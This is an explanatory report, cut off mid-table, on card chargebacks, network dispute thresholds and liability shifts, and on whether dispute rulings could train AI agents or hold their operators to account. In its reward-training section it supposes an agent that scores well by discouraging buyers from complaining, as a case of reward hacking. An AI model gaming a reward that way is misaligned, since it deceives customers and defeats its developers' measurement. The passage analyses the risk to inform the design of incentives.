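# Dispute Resolution Systems as a Source of Training and Accountability Signals for AI Agents

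## Card disputes and the idea of learning from them

In a card dispute, a buyer challenges a credit or debit card payment by complaining to the bank that issued the card. If the complaint succeeds, the bank reverses the payment, usually at the seller's expense. This reversal is called a chargeback. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026).

Every dispute leaves one party with a loss, and card networks use the record of disputes to influence how merchants and banks behave. A similar record might be useful for AI agents, which are software built on AI models to do things like buy, book or negotiate for someone. An agent that orders the wrong item, or promises a delivery date that nobody can meet, causes the same sort of dispute as a careless shop. Developers could train agents on the outcomes of these disputes, or the agent's operator (the person or company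 that deploys it) could be held responsible for them. Whether either would work depends on who decides the disputes and what evidence they use.

### One $80 purchase

A card payment involves five parties. The cardholder buys from the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card, and the acquirer is the bank that processes card payments for the merchant. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages and money between the two banks and sets the rules that both accept when they join.

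Suppose a buyer in the United States orders an $80 desk lamp online on 1 March and pays with a Visa credit card. The merchant promises delivery by 10 March, but the buyer sees no lamp. The stages and time limits below come from Visa's April 2024 rulebook (Visa, 2024). Chargeflow, a chargeback software company, lists the same main limits for 2026. Other card networks set their own limits.

**Complaint.** The buyer must first try to settle with the merchant. If that fails, the buyer goes to the issuer, which decides whether the complaint meets the network's conditions. The issuer describes the purchase and certifies that the goods did not arrive by the expected date and that the buyer tried to settle with the merchant. It does not need proof that the lamp is missing. The issuer must add a signed letter or its secure online equivalent only when a cardholder disputes three or more purchases from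 one merchant within 30 days as undelivered. The issuer has until 8 July, which is 120 days from the last date the buyer expected the lamp. The merchant still has the $80.

**Provisional credit and chargeback.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, described the next step in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023) against a firm that contests chargebacks for merchants. The issuer credits the buyer's account and notifies the acquirer. The issuer also claims the $80 from the acquirer through the network. The acquirer looks into the sale and, if the dispute seems valid, deducts the money from the merchant's account. If that account is empty, the acquirer bears the loss, as Visa warns in its guide for merchants. The buyer can now use the $80, but the credit is provisional.

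**Representment.** The merchant can accept the loss or contest it by sending a representment, a reply with evidence that the charge was valid. The acquirer has 30 days from the chargeback to file the representment, and acquirers often give merchants less time than that. For a missing lamp, the useful evidence is proof that the buyer or someone authorised by the buyer received it. If the merchant produces a courier's record of delivery on 9 March, the acquirer files it and the $80 moves back to the acquirer. The issuer then reviews the evidence and debits the buyer's account again if it finds the charge valid. Software is taking over some of this work. In April 2026, Visa announced tools that draft representments with generative AI, predict the merchant's chance of winning and summarise the merchant's documents for the issuer.

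In the second round, the buyer answers that the courier's photograph shows a different front door. The issuer has 30 days to send the case back, which networks call pre-arbitration, and it needs a reason such as new information. The acquirer then has 30 days to refuse or accept, and accepting returns the $80 to the issuer. A bank that misses a deadline loses the dispute, so a loss by default is not evidence of whether the lamp arrived.

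**Arbitration.** After a refusal, the issuer has 10 days to ask the network for a ruling. Visa decides from the written file, and neither bank may submit a document it has not already shown the other. A bank can appeal only with new evidence and only if at least $5,000 is at stake, so a ruling in the $80 lamp case would be final. The banks would probably drop the case before arbitration, because Visa's fee has been $600 since April 2025, according to Chargeflow. If every party used its full time, the issuer would request arbitration on 16 October, seven and a half months after the sale.

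If the buyer says that a thief used the card, Visa's rules for fraud claims leave the $80 with the issuer after the merchant replies, unless the issuer accepts the reply. To get the money back, the acquirer has to request arbitration. So if neither side takes the dispute further, the merchant tends to keep the money in a contested delivery case, while the buyer's side tends to keep it in a fraud case. The order of the steps produces this difference, regardless of the facts of the sale.

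### The law and the networks' private rules

In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act and Regulation Z, which implements it, govern disputes over credit card bills. The cardholder sends the issuer a notice that identifies the account, the amount and the reasons for suspecting an error (U.S. Code, billing-error section). The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). Meanwhile, the cardholder may withhold the disputed amount. According to the law firm Akerman, the issuer may not file an adverse credit report about that amount, or close the account because the cardholder made a good-faith claim.

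An issuer may also credit the customer without investigating. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its official commentary on Regulation Z that such a credit creates no presumption that an error occurred. This limits what can be learned from dispute records, because a refund may mean only that the bank thought an $80 charge was not worth investigating.

Debit cards come under a different statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and its Regulation E. Benton (2025) sets out the timetable in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. It can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for a point-of-sale debit purchase, if it provisionally credits the account. It may hold back up to $50 of that credit when it has reason to suspect an unauthorised transfer. If the cardholder denies authorising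 a payment, the bank has to prove the authorisation, and it may not delay its investigation until the cardholder has raised the dispute with the merchant. The regulation's list of errors covers unauthorised and incorrect transfers but not goods that fail to arrive. A debit cardholder whose purchase never arrives therefore relies mainly on the network's rules, whereas Regulation Z treats non-delivery as a billing error for credit cards.

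The network rules are private contracts. *The Next AI Frontier*, an article by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine on purchases by AI agents, explains how they fit with the statutes. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments, typically at $50 for credit cards and at up to $500 for debit cards, and the networks promise zero liability on certain conditions. The issuer therefore pays first, but the chargeback rules let it pass the loss to the acquirer, and so to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the cardholder authorised the payment.

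One dispute can therefore have several outcomes. Federal law governs what the issuer owes its customer, the network's rules govern what the two banks owe each other, and the merchant's contract with the acquirer determines most of what the merchant owes. The timetables also differ. A delivery dispute can take 100 days to go from chargeback to a request for arbitration, but Regulation Z gives the issuer at most 90 days to answer its customer, so the issuer may have to refund the buyer permanently before it knows whether it will recover the money.

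### Kinds of claim

Visa sorts disputes into fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. Authorisation disputes concern merchants who never obtained the card issuer's approval for the payment at the time of sale, or who went ahead after the issuer refused.

| Claim | What the buyer's side states | How the merchant can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | The cardholder denies taking part in the payment, and the issuer reports the fraud to the network | Links between the cardholder and the purchase, such as delivery to an address that matches the issuer's records, or a device, email address and phone number that also appear in an undisputed purchase |
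| Not received | The goods or services did not arrive at the agreed time or place | Proof of receipt, or for an airline ticket, proof that the flight departed |
| Not as described | What was wrong, and when the cardholder returned the goods or tried to | Proof that the goods matched their description, with a rebuttal of the complaint |
| Processing error | For example, the merchant charged twice for one sale | Separate receipts for two sales |

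Some of these claims are better evidence about a merchant than others. Records can settle most double charges and many missing parcels. Disputes about quality are harder to settle, and Visa suggests that a merchant may need a neutral third party's opinion on something like a car repair. Visa declines to judge the quality of restaurant food at all, and its rulebook gives the example of a burger that arrives cold. When a payment is unauthorised, the merchant may have done nothing wrong. It can promptly ship a real lamp to a thief and still lose the $80. Some buyers also dispute valid charges, by mistake or on purpose, which merchants call friendly fraud.

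### How reward training works

The AI model inside an agent contains billions of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each possible response. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Developers repeat this process many times.

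A basic version of the adjustment is:

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log p(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, s for the situation, a for the action the model took, and p(a | s) for the probability of that action in that situation. The gradient, ∇ log p(a | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. R is the reward, b is the average reward in similar situations, and α sets the step size. The algorithm moves the parameters along the gradient when R is above b and in the opposite direction when R is below b.

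Suppose the lamp merchant uses an AI agent to answer customers. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each sale that ends without a lost dispute and 0 otherwise. If 98% of sales end well, b is 0.98. A good sale then has a weight of +0.02 in the formula and a lost dispute has a weight of −0.98, so one dispute wrongly decided against the merchant would affect the model as much as 49 ordinary sales.

Rewards can come from a program that checks the result, from people who rate it, or from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict human or institutional judgments. Dispute rulings could serve as rewards directly. They could also train a reward model, which could then score conduct that nobody had disputed. With either method, the algorithm uses only the reward number, so an agent that discouraged buyers from complaining could score as well as one that gave accurate delivery dates.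 Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

### Training signals and accountability signals

Suppose the merchant's agent promised delivery by 10 March without checking the stock, and the merchant lost the dispute. That ruling can be used in two different ways.

The developer can use the ruling as a training signal by converting it into a reward, which makes the model less likely to promise dates without checking. The ruling can also serve as an accountability signal, which changes what the operator pays or what the agent may do. For instance, the merchant loses the $80 or has to stop the agent from promising dates at all. This leaves the model unchanged but gives the operator a reason to fix the problem and lets it choose how, perhaps by connecting the agent to the stock list. Networks already apply this kind of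 pressure when they penalise merchants with too many disputes.

Training requires more of the record than accountability does. Someone has to trace a ruling in October back to one message in March, and do this for many cases, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The merchant may well rent the model from a developer who never hears about the dispute. Accountability, by contrast, requires an operator who can be found and can pay. A wrong ruling against a merchant costs $80, which someone can repay, but training on wrong rulings can change how the model treats every later customer.

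Card networks have long experience with accountability, but they have not used the dispute process to train AI agents. Their history provides evidence of how charges and restrictions affect businesses. For training, it is mainly useful as a model for collecting judged cases.

Even so, training on such cases is attractive. Developers often rely on paid raters who compare two answers on a screen, have nothing to gain or lose and never find out what happened next. In a dispute, the buyer of the lamp has $80 at stake, the merchant has a reason to dig out the courier's record, and the lamp has either arrived or not by the time anyone rules. The person who rules is also neither the agent nor its operator. In card disputes that person is fully separate from both sides only at arbitration, and an $80 case will more likely end with the issuer, whose customer is the buyer. But unlike a developer grading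 its own model, the issuer did not build the merchant's agent and does not profit from giving it a good score.

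## Dispute and fraud thresholds: how networks penalise merchants and their banks

Losing one $80 dispute gives a merchant little reason to change how it works. Card networks create a stronger reason by comparing each merchant's disputes with its sales every month and charging the merchant's bank, known as the acquirer, if the ratio is too high. The acquirer can pass the charge on, demand changes or stop processing the merchant's payments. The networks calculate the ratio from complaints, before anyone has ruled on them.

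### Visa's ratio

In April 2025, Visa merged three older schemes into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, or VAMP. Visa defines the central measure in a fact sheet:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

Each term is a number of events in one month, so a disputed $80 lamp counts as much as a disputed $2,000 sofa. The ratio covers only card-not-present payments, such as online and telephone orders. An issuer sends the network a fraud report when it suspects that the cardholder did not authorise a payment, according to the *Monitoring program FAQ* from Stripe, a company that processes card payments for merchants.

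Visa leaves two kinds of event out of the count. It excludes a dispute that the merchant settles through a pre-dispute service, which lets the merchant refund the buyer before the complaint becomes a formal dispute. It also excludes a fraud report if the merchant's records qualify as what Visa calls Compelling Evidence 3.0, which is meant to show that the real cardholder took part in the purchase. Both exclusions depend on when Visa extracts its data, so a late settlement may still count.

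Visa classes an acquirer as "above standard" at 0.5% and "excessive" at 0.7%, measured across all its merchants. The limit for a single merchant was 2.2% in most regions until 1 April 2026, when Visa lowered it to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, the European Union and Asia Pacific. Latin America already had the 1.5% limit. In these regions, the limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa keep the 2.2% limit, with a minimum of 150 events worth $75,000. Berryman (2026), in *The fraud report is a third ledger*, gave the same formula and 1.5% limit for the EU in late October 2026.

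Visa's fact sheet contains no prices, so the known fees come from processors and the press. Crowdfund Insider's *How Visa’s VAMP Program Affects Merchants and Acquirers* (2025) reports that Visa first planned to charge $5 per event at the above-standard level and $10 at the excessive level. By April 2026 the fees were $4 and $8, and a merchant over its own limit paid $8 per event, according to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026). First offenders get three months' grace, though the payment company Antom says this applies only to merchants with no breach in the previous 12 months.

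### One month at one merchant

Suppose the lamp merchant takes 100,000 online Visa payments in a month and has 900 fraud reports and 700 disputes.

(900 + 700) ÷ 100,000 = 1.6%

The merchant is over both limits, with 1,600 events against a limit of 1,500 and a ratio of 1.6% against a limit of 1.5%. After any grace period, the fee of $8 per event comes to $12,800 for the month.

Now suppose the merchant settles 200 of the disputes through a pre-dispute service, without changing its deliveries or its checks for stolen cards. The count falls to 1,400 and the ratio to 1.4%. According to Stripe, a merchant in most regions leaves the programme when either figure drops below the limit, so this merchant would leave. At $80 each, the refunds cost $16,000, though the merchant would have lost part of that anyway in disputes it could not win.

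### Complaints count before anyone rules

The 1,600 events may involve far fewer than 1,600 purchases. Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs* points out that Visa counts a purchase twice if the issuer files both a fraud report and a dispute, as it may when a thief buys a lamp with a stolen card. If issuers had also reported all 700 disputed purchases as fraud, only 900 purchases, or 0.9% of the total, were disputed or reported as fraud. If there was no overlap, the share was 1.6%, but the ratio is the same in both cases.

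Visa's original plan avoided most of this double counting. The processor Checkout.com explains in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* that the earlier formula added only non-fraud disputes to the fraud reports. Visa later added fraud disputes too, and raised the limits and cut the fees to compensate. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) describes the fraud reports as "undisputed fraud", which would rule out an overlap, but Visa's published formula has no step that removes duplicates.

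Double counting makes stolen cards weigh more heavily than bad service. A merchant that ships 800 lamps to thieves can accumulate 1,600 events, while one that fails to deliver 800 lamps accumulates 800 if every buyer disputes the charge. A refund does not erase a fraud report. Stripe notes that issuers must report suspected fraud on any payment the merchant has collected, even after a refund, but don't have to if the merchant cancels the payment before collecting it. Merchants therefore benefit from checking suspicious orders before collecting payment. The report also counts when the issuer bears the loss, as Berryman shows, so a merchant can lose no money on a fraud and still move closer to the limit.

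Disputes count even if the merchant wins them. If the lamp merchant contested all 700 disputes and won 400, its ratio would still be 1.6%. According to Stripe, networks count disputes this way because they would otherwise have to wait months for the outcomes, and because they mainly want merchants to prevent disputes. The delay is a real problem, since the lamp dispute from March could still be unresolved in October. But it means that Visa's main scheme for holding merchants to account penalises them for accusations, regardless of the rulings. If a network applied the same formula to AI agents, their operators would have a reason to avoid all complaints, including false ones, and winning a dispute would not improve their ratio.

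Timing can also distort the ratio. Visa counts a dispute in the month it receives it, regardless of when the purchase took place. Suppose a gift shop processes 200,000 payments in December and 100,000 in January. If 1,600 events arrive in January, all about December purchases, Visa's ratio for January is 1.6%, although only 0.8% of December's payments led to an event. A fast-growing merchant benefits from this method, because events from last month's smaller sales are divided by this month's larger sales.

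### How acquirers police merchants

The lamp merchant has a contract with the acquirer but not with Visa. *Introducing VAMP*, published by Visa's dispute-management business, Verifi, states that the acquirer is accountable for excessive risk taken by any merchant in its portfolio, including those that reach it through a payment facilitator. A payment facilitator is a company that signs up many merchants and handles their payments.

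Suppose the lamp merchant's acquirer processes two million payments a month. The lamp merchant accounts for 5% of them, and the other merchants together have a ratio of 0.45%.

| Lamp merchant | Events across the portfolio | Acquirer's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.6% | 8,550 + 1,600 = 10,150 | 0.51%, above standard |
| Falls to 1.4% | 8,550 + 1,400 = 9,950 | 0.498%, just under the limit |
| Leaves | 8,550 | 0.45% |

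One merchant can therefore push the whole portfolio over the limit. When an acquirer is in breach, Visa's charges apply to each of its merchants with a ratio of 0.5% or more, as PayPal explains. A merchant at 0.6% could owe $4 or $8 per event, depending on the acquirer's level, despite being far below its own 1.5% limit. *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*, by the processor Tabapay, explains that Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the fees to the merchants that raised the ratio.

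Acquirers can also impose measures that cost a merchant more than the fees do. Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026) lists limits on payment volume, a reserve of the merchant's money held against future losses, a compulsory plan to reduce disputes, and removal. Redo has an interest in making the threat sound serious because it sells a service that helps merchants settle complaints early. But the arithmetic above supports its main point, since an acquirer with a limit of 0.5% cannot keep many merchants at 1.4%. Redo adds that acquirers commonly set internal limits below Visa's.

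This arrangement makes enforcement the job of a firm that handles the merchant's money and can act quickly. It also gives that firm a reason to drop a merchant when helping the merchant would cost more than its business is worth, which is most likely with small merchants.

For AI agents, the same arrangement would need a firm that operators cannot do without and that loses money when they misbehave. When an agent sells lamps for a merchant, the acquirer is already such a firm. An agent that negotiates a lease or gives advice may not depend on one, and then nobody would enforce a limit on its dispute ratio.

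### Mastercard's programmes and the older Visa limits

Mastercard puts more weight on how long a merchant stays over the limit. The Mastercard figures below come from Stripe, and the older Visa figures come from Visa's April 2024 rulebook.

| Programme | Ratio | Merchant limits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAMP, most regions, since April 2026 | Fraud reports and disputes ÷ the same month's payments | 1,500 events and 1.5% | $8 per event |
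| Mastercard, excessive | Chargebacks ÷ the previous month's payments | 100 chargebacks and 1.5% | $1,000 in month 2, rising to $100,000 a month from month 19 |
| Mastercard, high excessive | Chargebacks ÷ the previous month's payments | 300 chargebacks and 3% | $1,000 in month 2, rising to $200,000 a month from month 19 |
| Visa's dispute programme in 2024 | Disputes ÷ sales transactions | 100 disputes and 0.9% | Fees from month 5, possible disqualification in month 12 |

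Stripe's FAQ still gives 1% as Mastercard's lower limit. Its more detailed guide gives 1.5%.

A merchant that spends 12 months in a row at Mastercard's lower level pays $192,000 in fines. From the fourth month it also pays $5 for each chargeback above 300. It must stay below the limit for three consecutive months to leave. As with Visa, chargebacks that the merchant wins still count.

The two networks can treat the same conduct differently. If the lamp merchant had identical figures with Mastercard, its ratio would be 0.7%, less than half the limit, because this programme excludes fraud reports. Mastercard's separate fraud programme covers merchants with at least 1,000 online payments, more than $50,000 in fraud chargebacks and a fraud chargeback rate above 0.5%. In most countries it applies only if the merchant uses 3-D Secure, in which the issuer checks the buyer's identity, on no more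 than 10% of its payments. Mastercard therefore considers whether the merchant adopted a safeguard, whereas VAMP mostly measures results. Mastercard also relies on acquirers to identify and report their own merchants each month, so an acquirer could protect a profitable one.

Visa's older system measured disputes and fraud separately, and measured fraud by value, with limits of $75,000 and 0.9% of sales. The lamp merchant in the example would have stayed out of both programmes, because its 700 disputes came to 0.7% and its 900 fraud reports, at $80 each, came to $72,000. Under VAMP it is over the limit. A shop with 120 disputes on 10,000 sales exceeded the 2024 limits but is now far below the 1,500 events at which the merchant limit starts to apply.

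The older rules also had some protections that would be useful in any such count. Visa counted only the first 10 disputes per month from one card at one shop, which limited the damage a single hostile buyer could do. A merchant that switched acquirers while in the programme kept its status. Visa could combine accounts that a merchant had split up, and it could permanently ban a merchant and its principals for changing the business's name to avoid monitoring. According to Stripe, Visa now groups payments by acquirer, market and the name on the buyer's card statement, so one business may have several ratios.

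### Losing the ability to take cards

Under the 2024 rulebook, the acquirer had 10 days in the first month to notify the merchant and investigate. In the second month it had to submit a plan for reducing disputes, and fees began in the fifth. By the eighth month the acquirer had to confirm in writing that the merchant knew it could lose the right to accept Visa cards. Disqualification became possible in the twelfth. Merchants on a stricter track, which included those with 1,000 disputes and a ratio of 1.8%, faced fees from the first month.

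Lists of terminated merchants make it harder for a merchant that loses its acquirer to find another. Visa runs one such list, the Visa Merchant Screening Service, in Europe, Africa, the Middle East and most of Asia Pacific. Under the 2024 rules, an acquirer that ended a merchant's contract for cause had to list the merchant by the end of the next business day after sending written notice. In most of these countries, other acquirers had to check the list before signing a merchant, but could not reject one solely because it was listed. Mastercard's equivalent is the MATCH list, and the dispute-software vendor ChargebackStop publishes guides on how to get off it.

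The list of terminated merchants carries a merchant's history from one acquirer to the next, which a monthly ratio cannot do. But each entry records an acquirer's decision to end a contract, and that decision may rest on a ratio that includes disputes the merchant won. If platforms shared a similar list of AI agent operators, its entries could also rest on disputes the operator won, and platforms would have to recognise operators that came back under new names.

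### Firms just below the limit and small firms

A hard limit makes a merchant's costs jump. With 100,000 payments, a merchant owes no fee of its own at 1,499 events but $12,000 at 1,500. Below the limit, the fee gives it no reason to improve from 1.4% to 0.5%. Mastercard's monthly fine has a similar weakness, since it is largely the same at 1.6% as at 2.9%. Merchants have the strongest reason to act just above the limit, where the quickest remedy is to settle some complaints or dilute the ratio with extra payments. Pressure from the acquirer makes the jump less abrupt, because every event raises the ratio for the acquirer's whole portfolio.

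The minimum count creates a second gap. A merchant with 50,000 payments a month can have 1,499 events, a ratio of 3%, without reaching Visa's merchant limit. A merchant with 10,000 payments could have the same number of events, a ratio of 15%, and still not reach it.

There is a good statistical reason for a minimum, however. A merchant with 200 payments a month and a long-run rate of 1% should expect two events a month. If events occur independently, chance alone will produce three or more, a ratio of at least 1.5%, in about a third of months. A merchant with 200,000 payments a month and the same long-run rate would almost never reach 1.5% by chance. An operator whose AI agent makes 200 purchases a month would have the same problem as the small merchant. Pooling the records of every operator that uses the same model would reduce the noise, but careful operators would then share the blame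 for careless ones.

Small merchants are not completely exempt. Stripe lists a lower "non-compliant" level of five events and 0.5%, at which Visa may charge fees, which is consistent with PayPal's account of what happens when an acquirer is in breach. In October 2026, Visa introduced the Merchant Elevated Risk Program in Asia Pacific to identify risky businesses before they are large enough for the main programme. Visa considers fraud, disputes and refused payments together and does not publish the programme's thresholds. It can respond by letting issuers dispute old payments after the normal deadline, and the merchant may lose its account. Unpublished thresholds are harder to game, but a new merchant cannot tell how close it is to them and has less information for challenging a decision.

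### Evidence that thresholds change conduct

The claims of VAMP's success come from Visa itself. Its chief risk officer, Fabara (2026), wrote in *What's possible when the payments ecosystem moves together on security* that early results showed trust and growth accelerating together when the industry "aligns around risk". The Paypers' *Visa extends the advisory period for the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program* reported Visa's forecast, made before enforcement began, that the programme would address four times as much fraud worldwide.

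Indirect evidence suggests that merchants pay attention to the limits. Stripe and PayPal have both built displays that show merchants their current ratio, and Redo built a product to settle complaints before they count towards it. Companies would be unlikely to build these tools if merchants ignored the limits. It is less clear how merchants respond. Stripe recommends easy cancellation, reminders before a subscription renews and honest shipping times, all of which would help buyers. It also recommends services that let a merchant refund a buyer before a complaint becomes a chargeback, which helps that buyer but may leave the cause of the complaint unfixed.

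The rise in Visa disputes since 2019 does not settle the question either, because the number of payments also changed and nobody can observe how many disputes there would have been without the limits. A fall in the average ratio would also be ambiguous, since acquirers can lower it by removing merchants whose conduct never improves.

The April 2026 change offers a better test. Researchers with access to network data could follow merchants whose ratios were between 1.5% and 2.2% before the change and compare them with similar merchants in the region where the limit stayed at 2.2%. They would need to include merchants that lost their accounts. They would also need to measure late deliveries and unwanted renewals directly, because prompt refunds can reduce a merchant's recorded disputes even if its orders arrive as late as before.

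## Liability shifts: changing who pays for fraud

A liability shift is a rule that transfers the loss on a fraudulent payment from one party to another, usually to the one that did not adopt a safeguard. Networks and regulators can apply more pressure this way than through fees. A merchant over Visa's limit pays $8 for each fraud report or dispute, but when a thief buys an $80 lamp with a stolen card, someone loses the full $80.

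### The cheapest preventer

The usual argument for liability shifts comes from the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. It can do this by placing each loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, even if that party did nothing wrong. That party then has a reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the losses it prevents, and lawmakers do not have to decide which safeguards are worthwhile.

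The economist Steven Shavell built mathematical models of accident liability in the 1980s. A much simpler version needs only two conditions. Suppose a safeguard costs c a year, prevents losses of B and causes inconvenience worth h to other people. It is worth having overall if:

c + h < B

A party that bears a share s of the losses gains from buying it only if:

c < sB

The two conditions match when the party bears the whole loss and the safeguard inconveniences nobody else. Suppose a new card terminal costs a shop $300 and prevents $500 of fraud each year. The shop will buy the terminal if it bears all the fraud losses, but not if it bears half, because it would then spend $300 to save $250.

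The party must also know about the risk, have some way to reduce it and have enough money to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when a party can't pay for all the harm it causes. A merchant with only $1,000 to lose has no reason to spend more than that to prevent a $50,000 loss. In card payments the acquirer covers the shortfall, which gives it a reason to watch its merchants.

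### Chip cards in the United States, 2015

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes copying much harder, but it helps only if the merchant's terminal can read it. The issuer has to replace the card and the merchant has to replace the terminal, and neither gains much by upgrading before the other does.

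US card networks addressed this with a rule that they announced in 2011 and 2012 and that took effect on 1 October 2015. The Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, sets out its terms:

| Issuer's card | Merchant's terminal | Who bears the fraud loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Merchant |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuer |
| Chip | Reads chips | Issuer |

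An issuer could therefore stop paying for counterfeits at shops with old terminals by sending its customers chip cards. Once customers had them, a shop could avoid the losses by replacing its terminal. EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* explained to merchants that the rule was not a mandate and carried no penalty for missing the date. A shop selling cheap sandwiches could reasonably keep its old terminal and accept an occasional loss.

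The rule spread chip technology effectively. The Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015) described issuers and retailers spending millions on cards and terminals before the deadline. By the time King (2019) reviewed the change for the Atlanta Fed, most US credit and debit cards had a chip.

Its effect on fraud is less clear. The best figures come from the Federal Reserve's debit card reports, which it must publish at least every two years. The latest is *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. The reports cover larger issuers, whose cards account for more than two-thirds of ordinary debit spending, and leave out credit cards. They measure fraud in basis points, each equal to $1 in every $10,000 spent.

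The Kansas City Fed (2025) found that counterfeit fraud on networks that have traditionally relied on a PIN, such as Star and Pulse, rose from 3.2 basis points in 2015 to 4.4 in 2017, then fell to 1.7 in 2021. Counterfeit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard did not fall over those years. By 2023 the rate was 2.2 basis points on the PIN networks and 8.0 on the others, according to the Kansas City Fed's February 2026 update.

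One reason is that US cards kept their magnetic stripes, which thieves could still copy and use. A chip also does little to stop someone from using a stolen card if the shop doesn't ask for a PIN. In 2023, fraud on in-person US debit payments was 14.2 basis points on networks like Visa's and Mastercard's, against 1.0 in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The foreign figures include credit cards, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

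The shift moved losses to merchants. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) studied chargeback data from payment processors and debit networks and concluded that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after October 2015. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, which uses the central bank's figures, puts merchants' share of all debit fraud losses at 49.9% in 2023, up from 46.9% in 2021. Over the same period, banks' share fell from 33.4% to 28.3%, which left cardholders with about 22% in 2023 despite the networks' promises of zero liability.

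Growth in remote fraud may explain the recent rise, which the coalition, a merchants' lobby, blames on Visa and Mastercard. According to the Kansas City Fed's breakdown, merchants' losses on in-person payments on that type of network fell by 1.0 basis point between 2021 and 2023, while their losses on remote payments rose by 1.1. Merchants already bore most remote fraud, so they would pay more as it grew even if nobody changed the rules.

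### Did the fraud move online?

Critics of chip cards often say that the cards pushed thieves from shops to websites, which economists call displacement. If so, the fall in counterfeiting overstates the cards' benefit. Total debit fraud losses rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, according to the *Fed report* (2025) from ICBA, a trade group for small banks.

However, a separate briefing from the Kansas City Fed (2025) found no significant increase in the remote fraud rate immediately after the 2015 change. It suggests that thieves had little reason to switch to remote fraud, because copying magnetic stripes and using stolen cards still worked in shops. If so, the weakness of the safeguard partly explains why there was little displacement.

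Chargeback data are also inconclusive. Hayashi and colleagues found that remote fraud chargebacks rose for some kinds of merchant but fell for all merchants combined, probably because their sample included too few remote payments made without a PIN. Remote fraud grew over the longer term, but so did online shopping. If a merchant's online sales double and 0.2% of them are still fraudulent, its online fraud doubles even if no thieves have moved from shops to websites.

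### 3-D Secure and cautious issuers

When a thief uses someone's card online, the merchant normally bears the loss. 3-D Secure, which card networks introduced in the early 2000s, lets the merchant shift that loss to the bank that issued the card (the issuer). The merchant sends the issuer details of the order and the buyer's device. The issuer either accepts those details or asks the buyer for further proof, such as a code or a fingerprint. If the check succeeds, the issuer generally bears the loss under the network's rules if the cardholder later denies making the purchase. These rules do not protect the merchant when the buyer disputes a charge because the goods never arrived.

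This fits Calabresi's argument. The issuer knows the cardholder's phone number and spending history, while the merchant may be dealing with the buyer for the first time. But the merchant has some influence, because it decides when to request a check. It loses sales when buyers give up at the extra step, so it may request checks only for orders that look suspicious. Authenticated payments could then have a higher fraud rate than other payments even if the checks prevented a lot of fraud.

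The shift also gives issuers a reason to be too cautious. Suppose an issuer earns 80 cents on each $80 lamp sale and loses $80 if the buyer is a thief. The merchant pays $50 for each lamp, so it earns $30 on an honest sale and loses the $50 lamp on a fraudulent one. Of 100 orders, 5 are fraudulent, but nobody can tell which.

| Who bears the fraud loss | Gain from 95 honest orders | Loss from 5 frauds | Result of accepting all 100 |
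|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | $76 | $400 | $324 loss |
| Merchant | $2,850 | $250 | $2,600 gain |

If the issuer bears the loss, it does better by refusing all 100 orders, including the 95 honest ones, which are then false declines. In this example the issuer would refuse any order with more than about a 1% chance of fraud, while the merchant would accept a risk of up to 37.5%. The example leaves out network penalties. It also leaves out the risk that an annoyed customer switches to another card, which would make the issuer less strict. Authentication itself also helps, because it can identify many of the honest buyers.

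This is the h in the earlier formula, the cost that the party deciding on a safeguard can ignore. Official fraud rates also leave it out, because they divide fraudulent payments by completed payments, and a refused payment is never completed. An issuer could therefore lower its published fraud rate while turning away honest buyers.

### Strong customer authentication in Europe

The EU went further and made authentication a legal duty. Its rules on strong customer authentication require payers to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Banks and other payment firms can skip the check in certain cases, including small contactless payments and remote payments they assess as low risk. The low-risk exemption covers payments up to €500 and is open only to firms with low fraud rates. Skipping the check makes checkout quicker, but the firm then bears the loss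 if the payment turns out to be unauthorised.

Payment firms put the rules into effect across the market by the end of 2020. The European Central Bank (ECB) reports in *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* that remote card fraud fell by 12% that year, to €1.28 billion, even though total card spending grew by 12%. The ECB credits the wide adoption of 3-D Secure, but warns that the pandemic affected both 2020 and 2021.

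Payments to merchants outside Europe provide a rough comparison, because the rules often did not apply there. The ECB's figures cover all card fraud on cards issued in the Single Euro Payments Area, which is slightly larger than the EEA:

| Cross-border payments, 2020 to 2021 | Spending | Fraud | Implied change in fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
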